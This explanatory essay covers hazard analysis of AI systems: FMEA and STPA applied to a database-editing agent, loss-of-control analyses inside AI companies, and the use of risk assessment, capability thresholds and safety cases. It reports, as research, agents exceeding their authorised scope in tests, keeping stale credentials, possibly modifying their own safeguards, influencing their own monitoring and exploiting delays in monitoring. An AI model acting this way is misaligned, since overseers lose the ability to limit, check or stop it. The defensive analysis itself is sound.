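Better models may behave more safely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, when tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and an agent might behave differently in another setting. Even under identical conditions, 100 cases without a violation would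 be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

Improving the model does less to fix problems elsewhere in the system. A model can't use information that the harness has deleted and the model never recorded, and improving the model doesn't close an unauthorised channel between agents. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that if a company upgrades both an agent and its checker, the two may make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes may be ones they both make.

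Replacing the model also changes how it interacts with the rest of the system. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. Liu and Han linked this gap to answers that reached the output length limit, which OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. A more capable model that writes longer answers could reach that limit more often, so a company that upgrades its model has to test the whole system again.

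## Hazard analysis of whole AI systems

Before testing a whole AI system, a company has to decide which dangers to test for. Engineers in older industries decide this with methods like FMEA and STPA, and researchers have started to use the same methods on systems built around AI models.

### An AI agent with access to a live database

An online shop lets an AI agent change its customer database. An employee asks for a change in plain English, such as "delete the duplicate accounts". The agent writes a script, or short program, to make the change. A test suite runs the script on a small artificial database and blocks it if anything goes wrong. The agent also writes a summary, which a human approver reads along with the test result. If she approves, the harness runs the script on the live database.

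One row of an FMEA for this system might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | AI agent; writes a script for the requested change |
| Failure mode | Script deletes accounts that are not duplicates |
| Cause | Agent treats two customers with the same name and address as one person |
| Local effect | Script selects too many accounts |
| System effect | Customers lose their accounts |
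| Existing checks | Test suite; human approver |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 4 |
| Occurrence (1 to 5) | 3 |
| Difficulty of detection (1 to 5) | 2 |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |

The row is useful because it would prompt someone to test the script on a father and son who share a name and address. But the shop has no failure rate to support the occurrence score, and the low score for difficulty of detection assumes that two checks are much better than one. Suppose one script in 200 would do harm, the tests stop 90 per cent of those, and the approver would stop 90 per cent of harmful scripts if she examined them closely. If the two checks work independently, one script in 20,000 does harm. If she trusts the test result and stops only 10 per cent of the harmful scripts that pass, about one in 2,200 does harm.

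For an STPA of the same system, the analysts begin with losses and a hazard:

- L1: The shop permanently loses customers' records.
- L2: Customers can't place orders or get refunds.
- H1: Records that the shop needs are wrong or missing in the live database (L1, L2).

They then set out the control structure:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Set the agent's permissions and the rules for approval | Incident reports |
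| Approver | Approve or reject a script | Agent's summary; test result |
| Test suite | Block a script or let it through | Results on the artificial database |
| Agent | Write and submit a script | Employee's request; structure of the database; test result |
| Harness | Run an approved script on the live database | Confirmation or error message |

None of the approver's feedback comes from the live database. That gap leads to the first of two unsafe control actions:

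- UCA1: The approver approves a script that deletes records the shop still needs.
- UCA2: The harness runs an approved script after the live database has changed in a way that makes the script harmful.

In one scenario for UCA1, the agent correctly identifies 1,200 duplicate accounts, some of which have orders attached. Years earlier, a developer set the database to delete a customer's orders along with the account, so that no order would be left without an owner. The artificial database contains no orders, so the script passes its tests. The approver sees a summary that gives the correct number of accounts but doesn't show that deleting them will also delete 3,000 orders.

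The agent, the tests, the database and the approver all did what the shop required. A better model might have checked for linked records without being instructed to, but the approver could not have known whether it had.

Other scenarios for UCA1 involve the approver's assumptions and habits. She may assume that the tests cover linked records, while the test writer assumed that she would check for them. Or, after approving 500 harmless scripts in a row, she may spend only ten seconds reviewing the next one.

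For UCA2, the script might list the 1,200 accounts by number. The approver approves it on Friday, 40 customers use those accounts to place orders over the weekend, and the harness runs the script on Monday. The harness might also run the script twice because it did not receive the database's confirmation. Deleting the same accounts twice does no further damage, but a script that adds a $10 credit to every account would add $20.

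The analysts can turn these scenarios into requirements:

- R1: The approval screen must list every record that the script would change or delete, taken from a trial run on a fresh copy of the live database. A program separate from the agent must produce the list.
- R2: The harness must cancel the script, leaving the live database unchanged, if it would affect different records from those on the list.
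- R3: The harness must use each approval only once.

R2 would stop Monday's deletion, because the new orders were not on Friday's list. It wouldn't stop the double credit, which affects the same accounts both times, so the shop needs R3 as well.

### From scenarios to an evaluation plan

The scenarios also show what to test, and at which level:

| Level | Test | Result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give the agent 200 requests, half of them with a trap such as linked orders | Scripts that affect records outside the request; summaries that omit an effect |
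| Interface between tests and database | Run old scripts on both the artificial database and a copy of the live one | Harmful effects that appear only on the copy |
| Interface between agent and approver | Show approvers harmful scripts that have passed the tests, with the old screen and the new one | Share of scripts they reject |
| Whole system | Process complete requests on a copy of the live database with simulated customers, while delaying approvals and dropping confirmations | Wrong or missing records; time needed to restore them |

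The scripts used to test the approver must already have passed the test suite, because an approver who catches only what the suite would have blocked adds no protection.

If the whole system processes a sample of 300 requests without damaging a record, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a shop that makes 100 changes a week could expect one bad change a week, so it should also practise restoring records.

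The plan needs rules for when to repeat the tests. Developers need to repeat the tests in the first and last rows when the model changes, and those in the last two rows when the approval screen changes. If developers add a table to the live database, someone has to add it to the artificial database too.

### Loss of control inside an AI company

The most detailed published application is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It analyses a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which a leading AI company uses a coding agent internally. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a composite reconstructed from public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

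Their STPA starts from six losses to the company and eight hazards. They wrote three constraints for each hazard: one to prevent it, one to detect and correct it, and one to repair the damage if a loss has already happened. Four of the hazards, with the first two constraints combined, are:

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| AI output enters the codebase without effective independent checks | Check it first; if unchecked output gets in, flag it and stop it from spreading |
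| Safeguards don't match what the model can do | Keep them matched; if they fall behind, strengthen them or restrict the model |
| The agent acts faster than people can detect and stop a problem | Keep oversight faster; if it falls behind, slow the agent or hold back its output |
| The agent influences the tests or monitoring that people use to judge it | Keep these independent; if they aren't, set them aside and rebuild them |

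The researchers then examined seven commands, such as shutting down an agent or changing its permissions, and used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios. A second copy of the model sorted the scenarios into general types. In one type, a manager withdraws a permission but the agent keeps using an old credential, which could easily happen at the shop.

Delay was a recurring problem. In one published monitoring system, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds could run 180 more in that time, so a correct order to shut it down could still come too late.

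They also compared the companies' published rules with what a complete control structure would need. The documents identify who can allow a model into temporary use before a full audit, but not who can pause or restrict it afterwards. The companies may have assigned that job internally, but an outsider can't check.

The researchers used Hollnagel's functional resonance method to look for ways ordinary work could weaken a well-designed system. Staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alerts that seldom find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each adjustment is reasonable alone, but all of them reduce safety at once because they respond to the same pressure to save time. Even careful reviewers may also check whether the code matches the agent's explanation, instead of judging the code independently, if they read the explanation first.

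Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the age of permission exceptions. Companies would give auditors the full figures in confidence and publish only summaries, since the details could help an attacker.

They say that testing a model alone would not have revealed these problems. That is plausible, because such a test involves no reviewers or permission exceptions. But they didn't confirm that any of the problems occurs in practice, and they declined to rank the problems without operational data. Some entries also seem to have been filled in mechanically. For example, the table of unsafe commands links shutting down a normally working agent to the hazard that safeguards don't match the model's abilities, although the obvious result of that mistake is lost work. *Systematic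 Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), a smaller study of an internal research agent, also supports the method's main benefit. It found that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

### A text-to-image product

Researchers have also applied FMEA and STPA to social harms. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees thought the two methods could give their work a useful structure, but saw the industry's fast pace as an obstacle. They were giving first reactions and had not used the methods on AI products.

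Many of the same researchers then tried both methods on software that generates images from text. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such software. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a product, and using the product to make art. For the first two stages they report these counts:

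| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining models in a product | 14 | 16 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the first row had clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that mainly one social group uses. The finished model would then serve that group badly. The researchers found this problem with both methods and had not seen it discussed publicly before.

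STPA also covered interactions between teams. In one unsafe control action, the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. An FMEA of the filtering steps has no obvious row for this delay, though an analyst could run a separate FMEA on how the teams work together.

One researcher led all six analyses, so the results from one method may have influenced the other. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, excluding interviews and workshops. That is short by the standards of aircraft certification, but the analyses were deliberately incomplete, and nobody checked the lists against harms that later occurred.

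### Probabilistic risk assessment without failure rates

The reactor studies of the 1970s combined failure rates for pumps, valves and people. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also find a path to failure that no analyst has diagrammed.

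Assessors keep the framework of probabilistic risk assessment but change the inputs. They work through a list of the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then assign each path to broad bands of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and record the assumptions behind each assignment.

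Assessors might estimate that the shop has a 1 to 10 per cent chance each year of permanently losing its customer records, and that the loss would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $100,000 a year, which justifies a $500 backup service but doesn't settle whether to spend $10,000.

Assessors who use wide bands can still leave out a connection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. At the shop, a single dependence, between the tests and the approver, made harm nine times as likely.

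Jackson and colleagues call the adapted framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote both papers. The strongest evidence would be separate teams assessing the same system and reaching similar bands.

### What capability thresholds leave open

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly start from the model. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as in hacking or biology, at which a company promises extra precautions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

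OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its Astra models might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It then required its strictest security for all work involving them, and much of that work stayed paused until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. Thresholds are practical for a developer that sells one model to thousands of customers and can't analyse each customer's system.

Jackson and colleagues describe a capability as a source of risk, not the risk itself. Suppose two shops use the same model, but one lets its agent delete order records while the other lets it only read them. Any test of the model gives both shops the same score, but only the first shop can lose its orders through the agent, and this could happen even if the model is below every capability threshold.

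Tests before deployment can also miss what a model does over long runs. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees who used a long-running model saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

A later proposal relies even more on thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed limit. They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains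 from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect changes to a model's permissions, tools or monitors, so any assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate would have to cover these.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is one way to make that judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough.

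In its safety case, the shop might claim that the agent can change the database without an unacceptable risk of permanent loss. To support this, it would argue that approvers see the real effect of each script, that the harness cancels a script whose effect has changed, and that staff can restore deleted records within an hour. The evidence would come from the approver test, the runs of the whole system and practice in restoring records.

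A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the system is safe enough before going ahead. Under a threshold, by contrast, extra precautions begin when tests show that a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its writer usually wants to deploy the system. If nobody at the shop had thought of the linked orders, the argument could look complete and still be wrong. The safety work on the Nimrod aircraft was biased in this way towards proving the aircraft safe. An STPA by people with no stake in the launch would help, because they would be looking for hazards rather than for evidence that the system is safe. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases don't by themselves supply probabilities or cover every risk, and suggest using risk models as part of the evidence.

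On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

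Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep unalterable records of the agents' activity. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. The automatic pause is a good way to address the delays that Carlucci and colleagues found, if the monitor detects the problem in time.

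These guidelines describe what a safety case should include, but they aren't a completed argument. They also cover only reinforcement learning, and the shop's problem would arise after deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was evaluating models together with their safeguards in research, internal use and public release. This is much closer to a system evaluation, but it is the company's own account, and readers can't judge the quality of the arguments from a list of procedures.

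### Can analysts study a controller they can't inspect?

STPA analysts need to know a controller's process model. They can read it from the variables of an ordinary program, but they can't reliably read it from the billions of numbers inside a language model.

Analysts have always included human controllers in hazard analyses, even though they can't observe people's thoughts. They ask what information the person had and what conclusions it supported. They can do this more exactly for an AI agent, because the harness can record everything the model received at each step. If the input didn't include the fact that deleting an account also deletes its orders, the analysts have found a problem without examining the model's internals. Rismani and colleagues likewise found hazards around an image model without detailed information about it.

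This reply doesn't cover a model that has the right information and still acts wrongly, perhaps in a way no analyst would expect. The safest response is to put the protection outside the model. R2 works regardless of how the agent represents the database, as long as the agent can't change the harness. That condition isn't trivial to meet. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could try to modify it.

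Deliberate evasion is even harder to analyze. Carlucci and colleagues warn that functional resonance analysis assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. When an agent may be working against its overseers, analysts also need tests in which someone instructs a model to defeat the safeguards.

### Keeping the analysis up to date

A company may replace its model several times a year and add tools every week, so an analysis can be out of date before anyone acts on it. Carlucci and colleagues identify this as itself a hazard, because a new model can be deployed overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one.

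Much of an STPA remains valid after a model upgrade, however. The shop's losses, its hazard and most of its control structure would stay the same, so the analysts would mainly need to review the scenarios involving the agent and repeat the affected tests. They could also list assumptions, such as "the agent can't change permissions", that would trigger a review if they stopped being true.

Language models can reduce the work of hazard analysis, with some risk. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI-assisted tool for STPA, whose developers then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that the tool might combine results from two versions of a model without any notice, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. Carlucci and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own scenarios, which they treat as candidates rather than a complete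 list.

### Deciding without failure rates

Without failure rates, a manager can't easily tell which of 35 types of scenario to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical modelling for loss of control because no such catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no historical rate to start from. For AI-assisted hacking, researchers can start with records of past attacks and ask experts how much AI changes their frequency, success and damage. But Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline to become harder to find as attackers use AI routinely.

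Companies can still measure some rates. The approver test measures the share of harmful scripts that approvers miss, and the shop can count how often its staff have to reverse a change. But these figures would be of little use for estimating the risk of a disaster expected once in a million changes. To guard against such a disaster, the shop would have to limit the damage any single script can do.

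### Does the analysis prevent harm?

None of these applications to AI measured whether the analysis prevented an accident. The researchers showed that the methods identify plausible hazards, which is a much weaker result. A company could complete every table in the analysis without changing anything in response.

Capability thresholds and safety cases also need to be tested against outcomes, so STPA's lack of outcome data is not a reason to prefer them. The case for trying STPA also depends on how much work it takes. If a few days of analysis reveal that an approver can't see what a script will delete, the shop can confirm the gap in an afternoon and fix it without waiting for a trial of the method.

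Researchers would need better evidence, though, to justify requiring the method across the industry. They could ask analysts to deposit a list of hazards before a system goes into use, then compare the list with the incidents that follow. A stronger test would assign systems at random to STPA or the company's usual review. If 20 per cent of systems normally have a serious incident each year and STPA halves that, the researchers would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable systems, so the researchers would have to recruit several companies or count smaller events, such as changes that staff later reversed.
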